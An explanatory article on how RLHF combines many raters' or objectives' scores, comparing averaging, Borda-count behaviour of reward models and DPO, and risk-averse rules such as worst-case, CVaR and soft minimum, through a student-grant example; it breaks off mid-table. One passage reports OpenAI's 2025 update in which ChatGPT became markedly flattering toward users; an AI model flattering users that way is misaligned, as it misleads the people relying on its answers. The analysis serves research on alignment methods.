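# Risk-averse and risk-neutral reward aggregation: what each keeps out and what each lets through

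## Many judgements, one score

Reward aggregation is the step in training or running an AI system that combines many scores for the same output into one number. Here, a judge is any source of a score, whether a person, a group, an objective such as harmlessness, or a reward model (a model trained on human comparisons to score outputs). An output's score profile is the set of scores it receives, with the share of judges that gave each one. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a score profile into one number.

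A risk-neutral rule averages the judges' scores, so a rise in one judge's score can offset an equal drop in another's. A risk-averse rule gives extra weight to low scores or subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The choice matters because developers train the system to produce whatever scores highly. An output that delights a few judges and mildly displeases the rest can get a high average, but a risk-averse rule scores it lower. Whether that is right depends on why those few judges liked it. They may have made a mistake, or the output may be useful to them and to hardly anyone else.

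### From comparisons to a score

A large language model, a system that writes text in response to a prompt, first learns from a large amount of existing text. Developers then adjust its behaviour using human judgements, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers rely on judgements because nobody can write down the full range of desirable behaviour, but people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can define one. So a rater sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In some projects, a second language model with suitable instructions picks instead, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes.

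The reward model turns these picks into scores. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by removing the part that predicts the next word and adding a part that produces a single number. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Here *r*(*a*) is the score of output *a*, and *e* is about 2.718. The probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is *e* raised to *a*'s score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to *a*'s score and *e* raised to *b*'s score. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either output. If *a* scores one point higher, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring it, which rises to 88% for two points and 95% for three.

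*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Two separately trained reward models can therefore make the same prediction for every pair of outputs and still have different zero points, so anyone combining their scores must first put them on a common scale.

To fit the model, developers calculate a penalty for each comparison, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave 88% to the response that the rater picked, the penalty is 0.13; if it gave 12%, the penalty is 2.12. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as the most common way to train a reward model, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for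 training a language model, uses a reward model of this kind. The data usually record only which output the rater preferred, not how strongly.

In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power of β*r*, where *r* is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 5, a response that scores half a point higher than another has its odds against that other response multiplied by about 12. Small errors in how the scores combine can therefore cause large differences in behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that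 some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. These methods also turn many people's choices into the behaviour of one system.

### Why the judges differ

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each output has one true score and that raters pick the lower-scored output only by chance. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

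Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call what this assumption leaves out "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a comparison but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater was, which criterion the rater applied, or the day of the week. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of summaries in a December 2023 talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*. Developers assume that raters' choices depend only on the quality of the summary, but they may depend on many things about the raters that nobody recorded. The reward model must still give each output a single score, so it has to combine the hidden contexts. *Distributional Preference Learning* proved that it does so by a voting rule called Borda count, whose result can differ from the average.

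Judges give different scores because people want different things, because objectives conflict, and because reward models err.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual answers behind two datasets that had previously been released only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses; in HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000. The researchers set aside ties and slight preferences, and found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

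The researchers sorted samples of the disputes by hand. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%, and outright errors in a response in 14% and 24%. Over three quarters of the disputes involved such things as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, which the researchers read as differences of taste and interpretation rather than raters' mistakes. The sorting took judgement, and the sorters agreed with one another only moderately. The same paper reports that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where the raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's answer instead of the majority's. A later paper, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), supports the view that more than noise is involved. It reports that repeated ratings often fall into separate clusters or opposite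 camps, whereas random mistakes would scatter them around one value.

However, some of the disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that not every split between two raters reflects a difference in values. "Slightly better" answers were so unstable that the researchers kept only the strong preferences for their tests.

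Differences in values can also be missing from the data entirely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between responses written to express different values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Opinion varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models to the same everyday prompts were so similar that they matched only 41% of the human preference scores. When the researchers drew four responses from a model, as a developer might to collect comparisons, in 60 to 80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed the values of economic and physical security. A rater who wanted such a response could not have shown that preference, and collecting more comparisons in the same way would not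 have helped.

One person's judgements can also conflict when they use two criteria. Half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, record which response raters found more helpful and honest, and the other half record which they found more harmless. A refusal to answer a dangerous question does well on harmlessness but badly on helpfulness. If a developer merges the two halves without recording which criterion each comparison used, the criterion becomes hidden context.

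Companies also combine objectives openly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and says the relative weight of these signals shapes the result. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became markedly more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several changes were released at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the new signal. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also conceded that one default personality could not suit every preference among 500 million weekly users.

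A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and then has to score outputs unlike any in its training data. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls the resulting uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and distinguishes it from randomness in the ratings themselves. The usual way to estimate it is to train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores for one output vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates this variation separately from the variation among human raters, because reward models can agree closely on an output that people disagree about, or the reverse.

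Disagreement between people and conflict between objectives remain even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the range of scores their own method estimates for each output need not narrow to a single value, even with infinite data. By contrast, a reward model's error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, provided that they cover the outputs in question and the model is flexible enough to fit them. But more data do not correct a habit that raters share. A rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes, and more comparisons of that kind would teach the reward model the habit more exactly.

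### The grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with an imaginary company whose AI assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else. The reward model receives the responses and the customers' choices but no information about income.

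Suppose that 20% of the students are low-income and 80% are not. Silence about the grant counts as zero for everyone, and the value of a mention is relative to silence:

| | Low-income students (20%) | Other students (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the grant | +10 | −1 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |

The +10 and −1 are illustrative, not measured. Using them also assumes that one student's prospect of affording college and another's mild annoyance at an irrelevant paragraph can be measured on the same scale.

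The score profile of a mention, +10 with weight 20% and −1 with weight 80%, has two readings. It may describe a population in which a fifth of the students gain and the rest lose a little. It may equally describe one student whose income the assistant does not know, with a 20% chance that the mention helps a great deal. In symbols, let *z* stand for the hidden context, *u*(*a*, *z*) for the score of output *a* in that context, and *p*(*z*) for its weight. The risk-neutral rule is then

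$$\bar{u}(a) = \sum_z p(z)\,u(a,z)$$

or in words: multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. The weight *p*(*z*) can be a share of the population, a probability, the importance of an objective, or the credence that a developer gives to one reward model in an ensemble. The arithmetic is the same in each case, and the same holds for risk-averse rules, whether they use only the lowest score, average the worst few per cent or subtract a penalty for spread. Someone who takes 5 for certain over a coin toss for 10 or nothing is cautious about risk. Someone who prefers an output worth 5 to everybody over one worth 10 to half the people and nothing to the other half is cautious about inequality, and one formula can express both attitudes.

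Moral philosophers have used the same equivalence. John Harsanyi and John Rawls each asked what arrangement people would choose for a society without knowing whose place in it they would occupy. Harsanyi argued for the average and Rawls for the worst-off, so the shared form does not settle which rule to use. The reasons for caution also differ from case to case. A person who takes many small gambles can expect the wins and losses to even out, but a low-income student's losses may not, because the student is still low-income when the next answer arrives. A low score from one reward model in an ensemble may be a sign that the others have made a mistake, whereas an honest low score from a person is that person's view of the output.

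### Minority outputs and manipulation

A valid minority output is an accurate, harmless output that a small group values highly and most others would not choose. The mention of the grant is an example, as long as its details are right.

Manipulation means changing the scores, or the answers behind them, to change the verdict. It can get a bad output accepted (promotion) or a good one rejected (suppression). In the grant example, high-income customers could suppress a good output by reporting a mild dislike as a strong one. They need not be malicious to do this. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ordinary preference learning already gives raters a reason to misreport what they want, because each answer pulls the shared system a little towards the person who gave it.

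Promotion can produce the same numbers as those in the table. Suppose the assistant recommends a worthless paid admissions service. A fifth of the raters have a stake in the service and score the recommendation +10, while the rest find it slightly irritating and score it −1. This score profile is the same as the grant's. An aggregation rule is a function of the score profile, so every rule, risk-neutral or risk-averse, gives the two outputs the same number. To accept the grant and reject the service, a developer needs information from outside the profile, such as who the judges are or whether the output's claims are true.

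## What averaging does, and what ordinary preference learning does instead

In the grant example, the average score of a mention is

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-1) = +1.2$$

Silence scores zero, so under the risk-neutral rule the assistant mentions the grant, although four in five students would rather it didn't. The average depends on how much each student gains or loses, as well as on how many gain and how many lose. A fifth of the students outweigh the rest when each of them gains more than four times what each of the others loses. For a group of 2%, each member's gain must be more than 49 times each other student's loss.

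Averaging also lets a few inflated scores decide the result. If the low-income students really gained only +1, the average would be −0.6 and the assistant would say nothing. By reporting +10, they could raise it back to +1.2. If scores have no upper limit, one rater in a thousand can outweigh the other 999 by reporting +1,000. A developer could cap the scores, but a cap of +3 would lower the average for an honest mention of the grant from +1.2 to −0.2.

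A developer who collects numerical ratings can average them without knowing anything about the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression, which picks the score with the smallest total squared distance from the ratings, gives the mean whatever the hidden context is. But most preference data consists of comparisons.

### Why a reward model ranks by Borda count

An output's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result rests on a theorem about fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to everyone's pooled comparisons. If the data is unlimited, pairs are drawn at random and the model can give each output any score, the learned scores rank the outputs exactly by Borda count.

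The proof is short. Training changes the scores until no small change would reduce the total penalty. For an output *a*, that happens when

$$\sum_{b \neq a} P_{\text{model}}(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P_{\text{raters}}(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The left side adds up the model's predicted chances that *a* beats each other output, and the right side adds up the real frequencies. If the left side were smaller, raising *a*'s score would reduce the penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an output with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent, so its predicted total is larger. Since the predicted and real totals match, the output with the higher score also wins more often. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who preceded Bradley and Terry.

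In the grant example, the 20% of students with low incomes prefer an answer that mentions the grant, and the other 80% prefer one that doesn't. To reproduce that 20% win rate, the model scores the mention about 1.39 points below silence. With the training strength β at 5, as in the earlier illustration, the odds of a mention against silence fall by a factor of 1,024. An assistant that used to mention the grant in half its answers would now mention it in about one in a thousand.

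This calculation assumes that students always choose the output they prefer. If they choose with Bradley-Terry noise instead, the high-income students pick the mention 27% of the time because they dislike it only mildly. Its overall win rate rises to 41.5%, so it still loses.

Borda count is not simply majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three outputs:

| Output | Scores | Average | Borda count |
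|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The raters who give B a 1 also give A a 0. A beats both B and C with 60% of the raters, and it has by far the highest average. But B beats C with 90%, which more than makes up for its narrow loss to A. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptance over depth of support, and note the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

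Methods that skip the reward model have the same property. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most widely used of these methods. Relative to the starting model, DPO most raises the probability of the outputs with the highest Borda counts. In one of the paper's examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the last third slightly prefer a medium length. The average favours long and short summaries equally, but DPO favours medium ones.

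Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues estimated political groups' preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make the problem worse because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase counts as another opponent.

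Real training departs from the theorem's ideal conditions. Some developers reduce each pair to a majority vote before fitting the model. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. In the table, it puts A first, but the grant still loses. A reward model must also score every output with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one output below another even when every rater prefers the lower-ranked one.

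### How Borda count flattens strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues also write Borda count in a form that resembles the average:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \sum_z p(z)\,F_z\big(u(a,z)\big)$$

Here *F*<sub>z</sub>, the cumulative distribution of the scores in context *z*, converts a score into the share of outputs that score lower in that context, with ties counted as half. The risk-neutral formula adds up the scores themselves, but this formula first replaces each score with its percentile in that judge's ranking.

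With only two outputs, a judge's favourite has a percentile of 0.75 and the other has 0.25, because each output also ties with itself. The Borda count of mentioning the grant is therefore 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35, against 0.65 for silence. If the grant were worth +1,000 to a low-income student instead of +10, the mention's percentile for that student would still be 0.75, and both Borda counts would stay the same.

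With many outputs, the flattening is strongest at the extremes. Suppose one judge's scores follow a bell curve. An output that improves from average to one standard deviation above average moves from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Improving from two standard deviations above average to three raises the judge's score by the same amount, but moves the output only from about the 98th percentile to just under the 100th.

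Large losses shrink in the same way. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) considers an output that gives 70% of users a gain of 1 and the other 30% a larger loss. The average turns negative once that loss exceeds about 2.3. With Bradley-Terry choices, the 70% pick the output 73% of the time, so their choices alone give it 51% of all comparisons. A reward model will therefore rank the output above the alternative, however large the minority's loss.

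Aouad and colleagues also show that the fit weights each rater's preferences by how unpredictable that rater's choices are. This result assumes that scores are weighted sums of an output's features and that the differences between outputs follow a bell curve. On a given pair, unpredictability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rater chooses the first output. It is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to choose either output and about 0.01 for one who is 99% certain. A rater whose preferences are twice as strong therefore has less than twice the influence.

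Flattening kept the low-income students from getting information about the grant, but it also limits the influence of people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that caters to those people could be dangerous. Flattening also removes the benefit of reporting +1,000, although raters can still gain by misreporting their order of preference.

### When comparisons can recover the average

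Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the two rankings agree. Each output has an average score, and the hidden context adds a random deviation to it. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, and that distribution is not too unusual, the output with the higher average also has the higher Borda count. Ordinary carelessness might meet this condition. The grant example does not, because the score for mentioning the grant is 8.8 above its average for a fifth of students and 2.2 below it for the rest, while the score for silence is the same for every student.

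Without some such condition, comparisons may not reveal which output has the higher average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations in which everyone scores output A at zero. In the first, half the people score output B at +3 and half at −1, so B's average is +1. In the second, half score B at +1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Half the raters choose B in both populations, so the comparison data are identical and a learning method must return the same ranking for each. That ranking will be wrong for one of them, even with unlimited comparisons.

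Noisy choices reveal something about the intensity of preferences, since people waver more when they care less. But this is not enough in general to recover the average. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to every model in which the chance of choosing an output varies continuously with the difference in scores, as long as the answers are anonymous. A developer who wants the average must therefore assume something about how preferences vary or learn something about who gave which answer.

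### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues make an assumption about how preferences vary. They still use anonymous comparisons and change only the penalty. The usual penalty grows with the model's confidence, but the sign estimator adds one point whenever the model ranks the wrong output first, so the best ranking is the one that agrees with the most comparisons.

The majority's preferences rank outputs by their average if preferences are symmetric, meaning that deviations above the average are as common as equal deviations below it. Raters then split evenly between two outputs with equal averages, and raising one output's average makes a majority prefer it.

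The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, built from real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini predicted how each person would choose between pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers fitted a scoring function to each person's predicted choices. They treated the average of these functions as the truth. The ordinary fit disagreed with that average on about 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on just under 8%. The angle between the learned and true feature weights, where zero is a perfect match, was 63 degrees for the ordinary fit and 41 for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also beat a method that kept track of which person gave each answer. The simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the sign estimator tolerates some departure from its symmetry assumption. However, a language model's predictions may vary less than real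 people's choices, or vary differently.

The sign estimator correctly puts output A first in the three-output table, which ordinary training fails to do. It does not help with the grant, whose benefits are concentrated in one group. When there are only two outputs, both methods rank first whichever wins more than half the comparisons, so the sign estimator also gets Aouad and colleagues' 70/30 example wrong.

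### Direct alignment with information about raters

Shirali and colleagues collect more information about the raters instead. They aim for the average partly because comparisons reveal only the differences between one person's scores. Adding 20 to both of the high-income students' scores would change none of their choices and would raise the average of both outputs equally. But it would reverse the ranking under the worst-case rule, which uses only the lowest score. Before the change, the lowest scores are −1 for a mention and 0 for silence; afterwards they are +10 and 0. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the users' scores avoid this problem. A risk-averse rule applied to comparison data therefore needs a further assumption about where to set each person's zero.

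Their first method needs only pairs of answers that the developer knows came from the same person. A 50/50 split might come from people who are all indifferent or from two firmly opposed camps. Indifferent people will often contradict themselves when asked twice, but people in opposed camps will not. Repeated answers thus reveal how much preferences vary, and the method uses this variance to correct DPO's predictions:

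$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) \approx \sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(d)\,V$$

Here *d* is the average difference between the two outputs' scores, and *V* is the variance of that difference across people. The Bradley-Terry curve σ turns a difference into a probability, and σ″ is its curvature. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. In a small simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average score. The correction is approximate, and practical estimators cannot obtain *V* from anonymous data.

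With much more information, the average becomes recoverable exactly. Suppose a representative of every user type judges each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each person's odds of choosing *a* over *b* are *e* raised to the difference in that person's scores. Multiplying the odds adds the differences, so

$$\frac{P(\text{everyone chooses } a)}{P(\text{everyone chooses } b)} = e^{\text{sum of the differences}}$$

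The sum is the average difference times the number of types, so a method that learns only from unanimous panels will learn the average.

The method discards every panel that disagrees. In a panel of one low-income student and four others, the differences sum to 10 − 4 = 6, so unanimous votes for mentioning the grant outnumber unanimous votes for silence by about 400 to 1, and the method would correctly favour mentioning it. But only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three user types, any training penalty of this direct kind that is guaranteed to find the right answer must ignore every disagreement. A developer therefore has to give up either the guarantee (consistency) or most of the data (sample efficiency).

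In a test with an eight-billion-parameter language model and three simulated types of user who cared only about length, the unanimous method raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct training. But to build the training data, votes on each pair were redrawn until all three types agreed, so the results do not show how much data the method would lose in practice.

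The suggested solution is to train a separate reward model for each type of user, average the models' scores and use the result to relabel the comparisons. This uses the disagreements, but the developer must know the types and pay to train several models.

### How much the missing information can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best possible average utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the system the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users may get, on average, only a third of the utility they could have had.

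Their model puts every person's utilities between 0 and 1 and multiplies differences in utility by a constant, here called η, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. A larger η means that choices follow preferences more reliably. If each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible outputs. The bound is about 1.08 when η is 1, 2.5 when η is 5, and 5 when η is 10. More reliable raters make it worse because, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain, choices that always follow preferences say nothing about their strength.

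The proof uses a population much like the students. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special output and nothing from the others. The majority gets a tiny benefit from every output except the special one. Gölz and colleagues set the size of the minority so that raters split evenly on every pair of outputs. The data then look like coin tosses, so no method can find the special output except by luck, even though it has the highest average utility.

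Ordinary RLHF does worse than the bound. Its distortion is at least about η when η is large, though never more than the square of the expression above. That maximum no longer applies when developers restrict how far the system may drift from its starting model, as they normally do. The distortion of RLHF and DPO can then grow exponentially with η or be unbounded, depending on how the developer chooses the pairs of outputs to compare. This can happen because the scores of two outputs may depend mostly on comparisons with a third that the system can hardly ever produce. Small errors in those scores can then decide which of the two it gives.

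Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound in every case that Gölz and colleagues consider. This method looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. It would still leave the grant unmentioned, because silence wins most comparisons with a mention. With utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a mention of the grant has an average utility of 0.20 and silence has 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. The corresponding η is 10, so this loss is well within the guarantee of 5.

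Brodkey and colleagues show that knowing which groups a user belongs to can help. Their method gives different groups different mixes of outputs and achieves the same bound within every named group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. An assistant with access to each student's income could similarly mention the grant only to those who need it, but it would no longer be choosing one output for everyone.

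### What "standard practice" means in a comparison

Researchers often test a risk-averse rule against an ordinary reward model, which usually means testing it against Borda count and not against the average. The baseline can change the conclusion, as the grant and its mirror image illustrate. Each row shows whether a rule prefers the output to saying nothing:

| Output | Average | Borda count | Worst-case rule |
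|---|---|---|---|
| +10 for 20%, −1 for 80% | Yes | No | No |
| −10 for 20%, +1 for 80% | No | Yes | No |

For the grant, replacing an ordinary reward model with the worst-case rule seems to lose nothing, because Borda count had already rejected mentioning the grant. But replacing the average with the worst-case rule loses an output that helps a fifth of the students a great deal. In the second row, the worst-case rule improves on the reward model by blocking an output that seriously harms a minority, but averaging would have blocked it too. An experiment therefore has to include the average as a separate baseline to measure the effect of risk aversion itself.

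## How risk-averse rules score an output

In the grant example, silence scores zero for every student, so it scores zero under every rule in this section. The assistant therefore mentions the grant only if the mention scores above zero. Its average score was +1.2, but all the risk-averse rules give it a negative score at ordinary settings.

### Rules that look only at the lowest scores

The worst-case rule takes the lowest score in the profile:

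$$W(a) = \min_z u(a,z)$$

A mention of the grant scores −1. The weights *p*(*z*) do not appear in the formula, so the score would still be −1 if all but one in a million of the students had low incomes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) applied the rule to ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They say a major advantage of the rule is that it has no constant to tune, but warn that its caution can reduce performance.

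A lower quantile allows for a few outliers. The quantile at share *q*, written *Q<sub>q</sub>*, is the lowest score *x* such that at least a share *q* of the judges gave *x* or less. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 0.01 quantile, which for the grant is −1. The grant's quantile is −1 for every share up to 80% and +10 above that. Because a quantile depends on a single point in the profile, it doesn't reflect how bad the scores below that point are. If 0.5% of the students had scored the mention at −1,000, the 0.01 quantile would still be −1.

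Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take account of them, because it averages the whole of the worst share α:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} Q_q(a)\,dq$$

In words, line up the judges from the lowest score to the highest, keep the first α of them and average their scores. With 0.5% of the students at −1,000, the CVaR of the worst 1% would be about −500. In the original grant example, the first 80% of the line consists of high-income students, so CVaR is −1 for any α up to 80%. Beyond that, some low-income students enter the average:

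$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{0.8 \times (-1) + (\alpha - 0.8) \times 10}{\alpha}$$

This reaches zero when α is 88% and is only +0.22 at 90%. For CVaR to favour the grant, a developer can therefore leave out no more than the most satisfied 12% of students, which makes the rule barely risk-averse.

### Rules that use every score

The variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

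$$V_\lambda(a) = \bar{u}(a) - \lambda \sum_z p(z)\big(u(a,z) - \bar{u}(a)\big)^2$$

The low-income students' score is 8.8 above the average and the other students' score is 2.2 below it. The variance is 0.2 × 8.8² + 0.8 × 2.2² = 19.36, so the mention scores 1.2 − 19.36λ, which is negative once λ exceeds about 0.062. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.5 in their main experiments with this rule, which would give the mention a score of −8.48, although no student rated it below −1.

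A λ chosen for one set of scores may be far too large or too small for another. If the company multiplied every score by ten, the average would grow tenfold but the variance would grow a hundredfold, so the grant would fail once λ exceeded 0.0062. The verdicts under the worst-case rule, quantiles and CVaR would not change.

The soft minimum is a smooth version of the worst-case rule. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), researchers at Apple, use it in *RVPO* to combine up to 17 objectives when training a language model. With the judges' weights included, the formula is

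$$S_k(a) = -\frac{1}{k}\ln \sum_z p(z)\,e^{-k\,u(a,z)}$$

Low scores produce the largest terms in the sum, and a larger *k* makes those terms larger relative to the rest. As *k* approaches zero, the result approaches the average, and as *k* grows, it approaches the lowest score. The mention of the grant scores +0.43 when *k* is 0.1, zero when *k* is about 0.19, −0.78 when *k* is 1 and −0.96 when *k* is 5.

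A small change in one group's score moves the soft minimum in proportion to that group's share of the sum. When *k* is 0.1, the low-income students have 7.7% of the influence, compared with 20% under the average. When *k* is 1, they have about four millionths of the influence.

Montero and colleagues show that if the scores are close together, the soft minimum is approximately the average minus *k*/2 times the variance. The students' scores are too far apart for this. Under the approximation, the grant fails once *k* reaches 0.12 instead of 0.19. The approximation also has no lower limit, whereas the soft minimum never falls below the lowest score.

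In their experiments, Montero and colleagues first standardise each objective's scores for each prompt by subtracting the objective's average over the sampled responses and dividing by its standard deviation. This prevents an objective with a wide scale from dominating the others, but when the judges are people, it can also remove differences in how strongly they feel. Suppose half of the assistant's sampled responses mention the grant. After standardisation, every student gives +1 to the responses they prefer and −1 to the others, so a response that mentions the grant averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The low-income students' stronger preference is lost before any risk-averse rule is applied.

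Spreading influence over several low scores also makes the soft minimum less sensitive than the worst-case rule to one unreliable judge. Montero and colleagues introduced errors into one objective's scores at a rate of 50% while training a small model. Neither rule detects unreliable scores, and random scores are often the lowest, so the worst-case rule gave that objective 2.1 times an equal share of the influence. The soft minimum gave it 1.2 times an equal share.

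### Estimating a score profile from anonymous comparisons

These formulas all need a score profile, which developers have when they combine objectives or reward models, because each score comes with a label. A pool of anonymous comparisons doesn't provide a profile, and an ordinary reward model gives only one number per output.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for this case. The reward model gives each output a probability distribution over scores, which represents how the score would vary with the hidden context. In the simpler version, the model produces two numbers for output *a*, a mean μ<sub>a</sub> and a standard deviation σ<sub>a</sub>, which together describe a bell curve. To predict a comparison, it treats each output's score as a random draw from that output's curve. If the rater chose *a* over *b*, the training penalty is

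$$-\ln \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ turns the gap between the means, measured in units of the combined spread, into the probability that *a*'s draw is higher.

Suppose *a*'s mean is one point above *b*'s. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that *a* has a 99% chance of winning. If *a*'s standard deviation is 2 instead, the chance drops to 69%. The wider curve reduces the penalty for a vote for *b* from 4.69 to 1.17, but raises the penalty for a vote for *a* from 0.01 to 0.37. With the means held fixed, the wider curve fits better if *b* wins more than about 9% of the votes.

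It takes comparisons with many opponents to show that an output's scores are widely spread, because two outputs with nearly equal means would also divide the votes on a single pair. If an output sometimes beats excellent responses and sometimes loses to poor ones, a wide distribution can explain its record where no single score can.

The second version is categorical. The model assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, so the distribution can have more than one peak. The penalty is again minus the logarithm of the probability that the chosen output's draw is higher, with ties counted as half:

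$$-\ln \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \hat{p}(u_i \mid a)\,\hat{p}(u_j \mid b)\,c_{ij}$$

where *c<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if score *u<sub>i</sub>* is higher than *u<sub>j</sub>*, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. Each output was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every judge's score equalled the number. From 0.8 upwards, half the judges gave twice the number and half gave zero. The method correctly produced wide distributions for the divisive outputs, without any information about which judge made each comparison.

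The distributions also provide a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means across outputs}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within outputs}}$$

If *r*² is 1, the output alone determines its score. If it is close to 0, nearly all the variation in score comes from information the model has no access to. With the true scores in the grant example, the two outputs have mean scores of 1.2 and 0. The variance between these means is 0.36, and the average variance within each output is 9.68. That makes *r*² about 0.04, so almost all the variation in score depends on who the student is.

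On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the measure fell when the two kinds of comparison were mixed:

| Training data | *r*², mean and variance | *r*², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
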